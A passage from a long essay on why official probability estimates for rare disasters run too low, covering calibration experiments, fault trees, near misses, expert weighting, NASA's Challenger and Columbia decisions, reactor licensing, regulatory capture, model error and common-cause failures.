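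Other experiments have produced similar results with many kinds of people and questions. CCSP (2008), a draft review by the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that ranges meant to contain the true value 50% of the time typically contained it only 20% to 40% of the time. Ranges meant to miss the true value 2% of the time missed it 5% to 50% of the time.

### Error bars on physical constants

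Physicists publish an uncertainty with each measurement, so later and more accurate measurements show whether it was large enough. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, made this comparison for fundamental constants such as the speed of light. They found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors, both in individual measurements and in the recommended values that experts compile from them. The underestimates in the recommended values are more surprising because, as CCSP points out, the compilers try to allow for sources of error that a single laboratory might omit.

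A physicist can calculate only some of the uncertainty in a measurement. If a physicist measures a rod 100 times with the same ruler, the scatter of the readings shows the random error, and averaging them makes it ten times smaller. But if the ruler is 1% too short, every reading is wrong in the same direction and the scatter doesn't reveal the error. The physicist has to judge how large such systematic errors might be. Engineers face the same problem when they take failure rates from another machine, because more data from that machine won't show how well it represents the new one.

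Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, says the people who compile physical constants face a dilemma between safety and precision. A wider error bar is more likely to contain the true value but is less useful to other physicists.

### When people say they are almost certain

Most safety claims concern very small probabilities, for which people's confidence is especially unreliable. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right (odds of 100 to 1 mean a 99% chance).

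| Odds stated | Correct answers if well calibrated | Actual correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 71% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 99.999% | 85% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 90% |

People were reasonably well calibrated up to odds of 3 to 1. Beyond that, their stated odds rose much faster than their accuracy. When they gave odds of 100,000 to 1, about the confidence that NASA's managers expressed in the Shuttle, 15% of their answers were wrong.

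A second group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration. They gave extreme odds less often, but when they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they were still wrong 17% of the time. If they had been well calibrated, they would have been wrong at most 2% of the time.

The researchers also offered participants a bet on which overconfident people would lose money. Players paid $1 for each wrong answer they had given odds of 50 to 1 or more of being right, and won $1 each time the researcher drew a red chip from a bag in which 2 of the 102 chips were red. Someone wrong on 17% of such answers would lose about 15 cents per question on average. Most participants were eager to play, which suggests they believed the odds they had stated. They lost considerable sums, which the researchers gave back.

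### The fault tree with missing branches

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice what a fault tree leaves out. They drew a tree for a car that fails to start, with six branches for causes such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked people how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

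Some people saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. The instructions warned them that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its share of the failures to "all other problems". The table uses the results that Slovic and colleagues give.

| Group and branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" expected on the pruned tree | "Other" actually given |
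|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

On the first pruned tree, students moved only about 16% of the missing share to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing, and chance may account for some of the difference, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one.

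In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would not start. This is closer to the mistake in a risk assessment, where leaving out a cause lowers the total estimated risk. Experts overlook real causes too. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

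The participants may have had a sensible reason for their answers. They may have assumed that whoever drew the diagram of why cars fail to start had included the most common causes. Fault trees would still be no safer to use, because a manager reading a reactor's fault tree may make the same assumption, and it would be wrong if the analyst had missed a common cause.

### Lucky escapes

Experience can make people more confident when it should worry them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. Both the students and the NASA participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and much higher than the one who had failed.

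In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data on the risk of failure but told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those who were told felt safer and tended to choose the riskier option.

A safe outcome justifies a slightly lower estimate. Suppose an engineer thinks a storm has a 10% chance of wrecking a machine, based on experience equivalent to 2 failures in 20 storms. If the machine survives three more storms, the estimate should fall to 2 in 23, or about 9%. But a near miss may also bring bad news that outweighs the good, such as evidence that storms are more common than the engineer thought or that the machine came close to breaking. The eroded O-rings on flights before the Challenger disaster were near misses of this kind.

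Near misses do not always make people complacent. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used stories about hurricanes and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more inclined to take precautions when the story made it clear that a disaster had almost happened. The wording of an incident report may therefore affect how people act on it.

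Professionals who get plenty of feedback can also learn the wrong lesson from it. Strigini describes experienced flight instructors who believed that praising a student for a good performance made the next one worse. A more ordinary flight tends to follow an unusually good one whether or not the instructor says anything, so the instructors were blaming praise for the effect of chance. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* reports a similar concern about pilots who fly by sight into cloud or fog and survive.

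### Several teams, one reactor

Nobody knows the true failure probability of a reactor's safety system, so researchers can't check an analyst's estimate the way they checked the embankment predictions. In the 1980s the European Commission's Joint Research Centre instead gave several teams the same problem and compared their answers. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviews four such exercises, on the reliability of safety systems, common-cause failures, human error and accident sequences.

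For the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams studied the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup supply of cooling water, at the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. They had to identify the system's possible common-cause failures and estimate their probabilities. *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability* (Poucet, 1988) reports that in the exercise on human error, fifteen teams from eleven countries estimated, among other things, how often staff would cause a failure or leave one undiscovered during routine tests and maintenance. The teams came from industry, electricity companies, licensing bodies and research institutes.

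Different teams reached different failure probabilities for the same equipment. Such disagreement gives a minimum for the error even when nobody knows the right answer. If one team calculates 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 10 or more. Close agreement would be less informative, because ten teams can all overlook the same accident. A company or regulator normally publishes only one team's work, so readers cannot know what another team would have found.

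### Scoring experts on known answers

Christian reports that experts are usually good at estimating averages and trends, and that the mean of several experts' estimates tends to be better still. But experts are usually too confident about their ranges, and averaging their best estimates does not correct this.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown good calibration. Experts first answer "seed" questions to which the analyst knows the answers. For each question, they give a low, a middle and a high value, which the true answer should fall below 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

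If *pᵢ* are those expected shares and *sᵢ* are the shares actually observed, the mismatch is

*I* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it by comparing 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, where *N* is the number of seed questions. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, but an expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight.

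Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. If an expert is well calibrated, about two of the true answers should fall outside the range between their low and high values. For the first expert, four fall outside, two on each side. For the second, eight do, four on each side. If the rest are split evenly around the middle values, the calibration scores are about 0.62 and 0.006. The first expert then gets about 100 times as much weight as the second if both experts' ranges are equally narrow. Narrower ranges would give the second expert a better precision score, but this would rarely make up for such poor calibration.

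A fair test of the method has to use questions that were not used to set the weights. Otherwise, the weighted answer has an unfair advantage, because the experts who did well on those questions have already been given more weight. The weighted answer should also be more accurate than a simple average, which is much easier to calculate.

Seed questions, which need known answers, are hard to find for rare disasters. An analyst can ask about recorded pump failure rates, but not about the true chance of losing a new spacecraft. Strigini asks whether a safety expert on electromechanical equipment can still be trusted to judge equipment that runs on software. He argues that people learn to make good intuitive judgments by judging many similar cases and finding out whether they were right. Hardly anyone could have learned in this way to recognize a system that fails less than once in a billion hours.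 An expert who predicts that a system will miss such a target may deserve more trust, having probably seen projects fail.

### Trick questions and other objections

Some of the overconfidence in these experiments may come from how researchers ask the questions. Strigini reports that people usually give a narrower range when asked for the values at its ends than when asked for the probability of exceeding given values, though the two tasks are mathematically equivalent. In the car experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

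Strigini summarizes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's better-known objection that people reason well about counts but badly about the probability of a single event. Many people miscalculate the chance that a patient with a positive test has a disease, but get it right when they see the same information as numbers of patients. Strigini accepts that this explains some of the errors but doubts that it explains all of them, since people may count fairly well and still remember dramatic events more easily than dull ones.

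Researchers can also make people look overconfident by choosing trick questions. Someone who judges causes of death from memory and feels 90% sure is well calibrated if memory gives the right answer nine times in ten in everyday life. The same person will look overconfident if a researcher picks pairs of causes for which memory is right only seven times in ten. Some questions in the odds experiment may have had this effect. For example, 30% of participants gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, which was false.

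This objection applies much less to physical constants such as the speed of light, because nobody picked them to mislead physicists. The embankment was also a real engineering problem, but people may tell its story so often because the experts did so badly.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a much larger study, suggests that overconfidence extends beyond students and trick questions about causes of death. It analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially likely to believe things that were false. They shared the biases of the general public, even though their work gives them strong reasons to judge uncertainty accurately. Friedman thinks training can reduce the problem. But the study does not show how overconfident an engineer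 would be about a valve, and Strigini warns that professions differ widely.

### From an expert's range to a published number

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 is the clearest link between these experiments and an official risk estimate. Slovic and colleagues point out that its team set their error bounds with the same procedure that had produced overconfidence in the laboratory. Lewis's review group and a contractor that had worked on the study both judged those bounds too narrow, as the experiments would have predicted. The study's central estimate, however, has held up fairly well for American reactors.

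Individual overconfidence explains other cases less well. Banks calculated value-at-risk with formulas that gave figures that were too high for years and then far too low. BP gave no probability for a spill. At NASA, several people had put the risk of losing a Shuttle or one of its boosters at around 1 in 100, so the agency did have experts with a realistic view.

An institution can also publish an overconfident figure even if its staff are not unusually overconfident. If ten analysts give honest estimates that scatter evenly around the true risk and managers choose the lowest, the published figure will usually be too low. Teaching the analysts about calibration will not correct the managers' choice. Tinsley similarly blames some failures to learn from near misses on dysfunctional leadership and others on basic psychology.

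## How organizations come to believe low estimates

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the documents on the Challenger disaster and concluded that people made a terrible mistake by doing what their organization expected of them. According to Psych Safety's summary of her work, nobody had broken the rules or risked lives they knew to be in danger. Many people had first explained the disaster as a gamble by NASA managers who were behind schedule and short of money, and so overrode engineers whose warnings they understood.

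### How O-ring damage became acceptable

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) described the "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of departures from the design as normal because no disaster has followed. At NASA it worked as a cycle. Hot gas damaged an O-ring, and NASA officially acknowledged a possible danger. Engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the Shuttle flew and came back. The next time damage appeared, engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, although the original design had allowed none.

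Suppose engineers accept 1 millimetre of erosion, then 1.3, and later 1.7. Each limit is only about 30% higher than the last, but after five such increases the limit has nearly quadrupled without anyone having decided to raise it that much.

*System Effects*, Vaughan's later comparison of the two Shuttle accidents, gives several reasons why the warnings were easy to discount. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with more, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. The worst damage came in unusual circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, its regularity suggested that the machine was working as expected. Many other parts of the Shuttle also had problems on every mission, so one more did not stand out.

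As NASA's standards changed, it waived the O-ring requirements instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger tragedy*. Because a waiver was an official procedure, staff could follow every rule and believe they had done everything possible for safety.

### Did the managers know?

The evidence mostly supports Vaughan's view that NASA had come to treat the damage as normal, rather than the view that its managers knowingly gambled. Managers who were gambling would probably have hidden the problem from their superiors, but Vaughan reports that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring erosion and, later, the foam strikes. Replacing those managers should also have helped, but NASA went on to accept the foam strikes after the managers responsible for Challenger had moved to other jobs or retired early. NASA also stopped flights to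 repair faults that it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, which it would have been less likely to do if the schedule always came first.

The decision to launch Challenger is harder to explain this way, because Thiokol's managers approved the launch the night before against their engineers' advice. Vaughan argues that budgets and deadlines had created a "culture of production", in which it seemed reasonable to keep flying and unreasonable to delay a launch to study an ambiguous problem. But documents cannot fully show what people believed, because a manager who hides his doubts may sign the same form as one who sincerely believes a risk is small.

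The other disasters need more than one explanation. UBS's risk controllers do not seem to have recognized the danger of its mortgage securities, but TEPCO had an internal calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami almost three years before the flood at Fukushima. TEPCO's staff had not become used to the danger through a series of smaller floods, so the company seems more likely to have deliberately put off an expensive change than to have normalized the risk.

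### Trimming the margins after success

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, put more weight on deliberate adjustment. They argue that repeated success makes people more confident of future success. In their account, engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep "fine-tuning" the system as they learn from experience. The fine-tuning makes success less likely, and it continues until something serious goes wrong. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Lessons Learned Murphys Corollary* describes the same temptation in test flying, where people conclude after a run of good outcomes that their criteria for going ahead were too strict.

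Suppose an operator starts with an accident risk of 1 in 1,000 per flight and reduces its precautions after every ten safe flights, doubling the risk each time. The chance that the first 50 flights are all safe is still about 73%, although the risk on each of the last ten is 1 in 63. The operator would probably be most confident during those last ten flights, when the risk is highest.

This theory predicts that risk rises during a run of successes. NASA's recalculation of the Shuttle's past risk only partly supports the theory, because it shows that risk was fairly level over the first 25 flights. NASA did make some changes of the kind Starbuck and Milliken describe, such as disabling the ejection seats and letting engine turbine blades run without the factor of two it had once required. But the O-ring joint was dangerous from the start, so it could have failed even if NASA had not trimmed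 any margins.

### Why the pattern returned before Columbia

After Challenger, NASA let engineers take part in every level of its launch reviews, kept better records of anomalies and gave astronauts a role in the final decision to launch. But the Center for Public Integrity reported that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that practices such as "a silent safety program" and schedule pressure "had returned" by the time of the second accident.

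NASA had never fully carried out one of the most important reforms requested by the presidential commission on Challenger, a safety office with its own money and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left each centre with a separate safety organization, funded by the activities it was supposed to check. Budget cuts later reduced the number of safety staff again. In 1995 an advisory panel called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system", a judgment that AIChE's *Self evaluation tool* quotes as a warning to chemical engineers.

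The board did not expect another period of caution to last. It believed that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would not keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years, according to Graham Warwick in FlightGlobal.

The pattern returned under different managers, which is good evidence that the cause lay in the organization. This does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, however, because she worked on the board's staff and wrote its chapter comparing the two accidents. NASA officials vigorously objected to the comparison, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*. They pointed out that even junior employees could now raise concerns that would halt a launch.

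Vaughan also acknowledges differences between Challenger and Columbia. Worried engineers had written memos about the O-rings for years, but she found no similar memos about the foam. NASA had expected to replace damaged tiles since before the first shuttle flight, so it treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem from the start. The Columbia accident board also found that an informal chain of command had operated outside NASA's rules, so Columbia was not simply a case of people following procedure.

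### How an estimate loses its caveats

NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. The reviews were open to everyone and deliberately adversarial, but the higher levels relied on the project's own engineers for data and analysis. Each level therefore built on the conclusions of the one below. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's division of work can keep senior people from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody hides anything.

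An engineer might report a risk of 1 in 1,000, provided that the joint stays above 50°F and the tests resemble real flights. Whoever writes the next summary might keep the number but drop the conditions. A slide for senior managers might then contain only the word "acceptable", so they can be misled without anyone lying.

A sponsor can also set the number in advance, as the committee overseeing the Wiggins study did when it replaced the historical failure rate of solid-fuel rockets. Sometimes an official reports a target as a result, as when NASA's chief engineer gave the Shuttle's design objective as its actual risk. People may also not notice how much an estimate depends on judgment. IEEE Spectrum quotes Ray Williamson, of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, as saying that engineers used subjective methods but talked as if the methods were objective, and fooled themselves.

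### The approval of the AP1000

Downer and Ramana (2020) argue in *Empires built on sand* that official estimates of reactor safety deserve much less trust than most engineering claims. People can see whether a bridge stands or a car starts, but a regulator has to approve a reactor before it runs, and no reactor will run long enough to confirm a failure rate of one in a million years. The estimate therefore depends on a huge number of tests, models and assumptions, and even small errors in them matter at such low probabilities.

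Their main example is the AP1000, which the NRC first certified in 2005. Its manufacturer, Westinghouse, claimed that a core would melt once in 2.4 million reactor-years. In an emergency, water from a tank on the roof would run down over the steel vessel around the reactor, and air would flow through openings in the surrounding concrete building to carry away the heat. The system needs no outside power for up to 72 hours, but the building has to survive an earthquake with the tank on top.

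In 2010, John Ma, a structural engineer who had worked at the NRC since 1974, formally objected to the approval of Westinghouse's revised design for a building. Westinghouse planned to assemble it from two types of factory-made module, and the weaker type would make up about 60% of the walls.

| Ma's objection | The NRC's reply | Ma's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker module failed a test of whether it would bend without breaking | The test was not designed for this kind of module | A new design calls for more caution |
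| Westinghouse could not run another test on either module | Computer models with cautious margins were an adequate substitute | The software was made for regular structures, and nobody could know which margins were cautious |
| The design did not meet the building code that both sides had agreed to use | The code was not mandatory | The NRC would be setting a lower standard than for other reactors |

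The NRC conceded that satisfying Ma would make the building more robust, but it approved the design because it said it had no basis for rejecting the computer models without specific information that their results were materially inaccurate. Downer and Ramana conclude that the NRC settled the dispute by procedure because the evidence could not settle it. This shows that a core melt frequency given to two significant figures can depend on which side has the burden of proof, though it does not show that Ma was right.

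Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive, also argued that moist air from the openings could corrode the steel vessel, and that the same openings would let any radioactive leak escape. Westinghouse replied that inspectors would find corrosion in time. But in 2009, inspectors at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania had found corrosion only after it had gone through the vessel's metal.

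Downer and Ramana say that the NRC's leading experts acknowledge in private that probabilistic risk assessment is subjective, and prefer to use it for comparing designs. In public the agency sounds more certain, partly as a matter of policy. A 2004 guide advised NRC staff to avoid saying "I cannot guarantee" when talking about safety, because such statements contribute to public outrage.

Supporters of risk assessment reply that predicting accident rates was never its main purpose. Benjamin Buchbinder, who ran NASA's risk management programme in the late 1980s, told IEEE Spectrum that the method's "real value" was in understanding a system and its vulnerabilities. This is a good defence of the method, but not of decisions that depend on estimates of total risk. For example, according to Downer and Ramana, the United States plans evacuation zones and stockpiles medicine for smaller radiation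 leaks but not for the most serious accidents, because officials consider those too unlikely.

Downer and Ramana also overstate their case in places. They write that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than officially predicted. That is true if one applies the figures for new designs to the whole history of nuclear power, but the American record is consistent with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. An estimate that nobody can verify is not necessarily too low. They reply that whatever engineers do not understand about a reactor also limits how reliable they can make it. But engineers can add safety margins against dangers they cannot calculate, and such margins helped Fukushima's reactors withstand stronger shaking than they were designed for.

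### Regulators close to their industries

A regulator could correct a company's optimistic estimate, but it may not do so if its interests have become aligned with those of the companies it regulates, which is known as "regulatory capture". The American offshore regulator, MMS, oversaw oil companies' safety while also leasing tracts to them and collecting the government's royalties from them. Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

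Regulatory capture can occur without bribes or bad faith. Nuclear experts often move between the NRC and the industry, and manufacturers do most of the analyses the NRC relies on. Downer and Ramana suggest that people with similar training and sympathies tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in similar ways. Some regulators also discover their mistakes sooner than others. If food inspectors are too lenient, people soon fall ill, but a reactor risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 for decades before anyone found out.

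It can also be hard for anyone else to challenge a regulator's judgment. The state of Vermont wanted to close an ageing reactor on safety grounds when its licence ran out in 2012, but the NRC had renewed the licence for 20 years. In 2013 an appeals court ruled that only the NRC could judge reactor safety. (The owner later closed the plant because it was losing money.)

Regulatory capture does not fully explain why a company ignores a warning. A weak regulator may allow it to, but the company still makes the decision. The owner of the Tokai Daini nuclear plant, which NISA also regulated, raised a wall after a new tsunami estimate.

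### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex, but people there usually have time to fix a problem before it spreads. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, and extra safety devices may make it more complex.

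Perrow's theory predicts that analysts will underestimate risk even in a careful organization, because they cannot list every combination of failures. It fits Three Mile Island well, where equipment failures combined with the operators' misunderstanding, but fits Challenger poorly, since a single known weakness caused that accident. Critics object that nobody has a reliable scale for complexity or coupling, which makes it easy to classify a system as accident-prone after it has failed. The theory also gives no accident rate, so even a long safe record does not clearly refute it.

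Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that did dangerous work but seemed to avoid disaster, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that people in these "high-reliability organizations" reported small errors, checked one another's work and trained constantly. In an emergency, they deferred to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on this kind of organizational theory and examined three organizations that managed high risks successfully.

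If these researchers are right, good habits can keep even a complex, tightly coupled system safe. But their evidence, like NASA's 24 safe flights, has the weakness that an organization may have avoided disaster by luck. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had never led to an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a series of alarming near misses. A navy also has far more money and time for training than most companies, so its methods may be hard for them to copy.

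### Organizations that had no disaster

Most of these studies begin with a disaster and look for its causes, which can make an ordinary practice look dangerous. Suppose 90 of 100 organizations tolerate small anomalies, and disasters strike ten of the 100 at random. On average, nine of the ten disasters will happen in organizations that tolerate anomalies. An investigator who studies only those ten may conclude that tolerance caused the disasters, even though the disaster rate is 10% in both groups. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues that researchers should take random variation seriously as an explanation for patterns in organizations.

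The same practices also occur without disaster. NASA's staff accepted anomalies on every mission, and most of these never destroyed a Shuttle. They had to accept some, because an experimental vehicle would never fly if every part had to behave perfectly. Normalization of deviance is therefore a poor predictor of which anomaly will kill someone, and is more useful for explaining why an organization might fail to notice that an anomaly has become dangerous.

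Experiments on near misses avoid the problem of starting from a disaster, because researchers decide which participants hear about a lucky escape. They support the claim that near misses can make people accept more risk. But they test individual choices over a short time, whereas Vaughan describes groups whose standards shifted over years.

Reforms are hard to judge for a similar reason. NASA flew 87 missions safely between Challenger and Columbia, and Vaughan points out that after the second loss it is easy to overlook any accidents NASA's reforms prevented. She also writes that researchers know little about organizations that started to slide towards disaster and then recovered.

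After the Columbia accident, NASA assigned a new engineering centre to review recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless, going back to the start of the Shuttle programme. A complete review could show how often the engineers had been right. The O-rings and the foam alone cannot show this, because both are cases in which the engineers were wrong.

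## What a calculated probability leaves out

Honest managers and well-calibrated analysts can still publish a failure probability that is far too low, because no calculation fully covers the chance that it is wrong or incomplete. This chance, known as model error, matters little when the calculated risk is 1 in 50 but can outweigh everything else when it is 1 in 100,000.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

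Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed the problem as a formula. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the analysis is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The total risk is the risk if the analysis is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed times the chance that it is flawed. A risk report normally gives only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if the analysis is sound.

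Suppose engineers calculate the risk of losing a spacecraft as 1 in 100,000 per flight. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 2% if it did. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 1 in 4,800, and about 95% of it comes from the possible flaw. If the engineers improved the design until the calculated risk was 1 in 10 million, the total would fall only to about 1 in 5,000. If the calculated risk were 1 in 100 instead, the same allowance for error would add little to it.

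Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful work contains mistakes. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives may depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These rates make a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a risk analysis plausible, but nobody has measured it. None of the samples consists of risk analyses, and a rounding error rarely turns 1 in 100,000 into 1 in 100.

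Mistakes can occur in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The physicist Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactivity helps heat it. Just putting wider ranges on inputs, such as pump failure rates, does not protect against any of these mistakes.

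### Are the added terms just guesses?

The obvious objection is that the reader in the spacecraft example made up both the 1% and the 2%. The total depends heavily on those choices:

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk when the report says 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 in 4,800 |
| 10% | 2% | 1 in 500 |

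The formula therefore can't give an accurate replacement for the reported figure. But leaving out the extra terms is also a guess, since it treats them as zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger decision with risks from AI, argues that people have to use imprecise and contested probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice.

The formula is more useful for showing what someone must believe to accept a very low estimate. If an analysis has a 1% chance of being flawed, that possibility adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the risk only if the risk given a flaw is below 1 in 1,000. Someone defending an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for the Shuttle's boosters would therefore have had to believe that, even if NASA's analysis was wrong, the boosters were at least 20 times safer than earlier rockets, whose failure rate Feynman put at 1 in 50.

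Mistakes can also make a risk look higher than it is, but Ord and colleagues point out that when the reported risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. However, their own example shows that a flawed analysis can still reach a safe conclusion. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

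The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the physicists' safety argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but anyone alive to make that argument would have seen that the Earth had survived, however high the risk. The corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. So even when a safety argument is flawed, the risk may be very small if there are other good reasons to expect safety.

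Some estimates are so low that giving the number adds almost nothing to saying that the argument behind it is sound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking at Oxford put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. Nobody can be that confident that the physics behind the estimate is correct.

Critics also worry that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do that, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. They also accept that people can calculate some tiny probabilities correctly, such as the odds of winning a lottery, which, unlike a new spacecraft, has a simple, known mechanism.

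Additional arguments can reduce the chance that a safety conclusion is wrong. The safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, each meant to hold even if the ones before it failed. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. But a single misunderstanding of gravity could undermine more than one of them.

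### Safeguards that fail together

Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses only if their failures are independent. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails when the first has failed. If the second fails in 1 out of 10 cases where the first has failed, both fail once in 10,000 uses.

Course slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe two pressure sensors connected to the same pipe. Solids can clog the pipe and block both sensors, or someone can calibrate both incorrectly. Safeguards can also share software, a room or a maintenance crew. Analysts can add such causes to a fault tree if they know about them.

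To allow for the causes they have not listed, analysts often use the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (*β*) is the share of one safeguard's failures that come from a common cause. If each of two safeguards fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is approximately

*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

With *p* = 1 in 1,000 and *β* = 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 0.9 in a million. The total is about 1 in 20,000, or 51 times the risk with independent failures. The table repeats the calculation for other values and for three safeguards:

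| Beta | Both of two safeguards fail | All three safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

With a beta of 5%, a third safeguard makes almost no difference. This is partly because the method assumes that a common cause always disables every safeguard. In reality, a faulty batch of parts might disable only two of three. Ma writes in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that analysts of American reactors mostly use more detailed models.

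The right value of beta is hard to determine. Punnekkat describes the beta factor as the de facto model because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it. The standard has a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as separation, training and testing. The answers give a beta between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and equipment such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem arbitrary. An engineer who improves only one or two practices may see no change in beta.

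The choice of data seems to matter more than the choice of model. IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reports that two benchmark exercises found the model unimportant as long as the data were consistent. For American reactors, Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* used equipment failures from the most recent 15 years. Fifteen years of data can show how often poor maintenance disables two pumps, but probably won't include a flood like the one that reached Fukushima's generators. The IAEA therefore advises analysts to model specific shared causes directly where possible.

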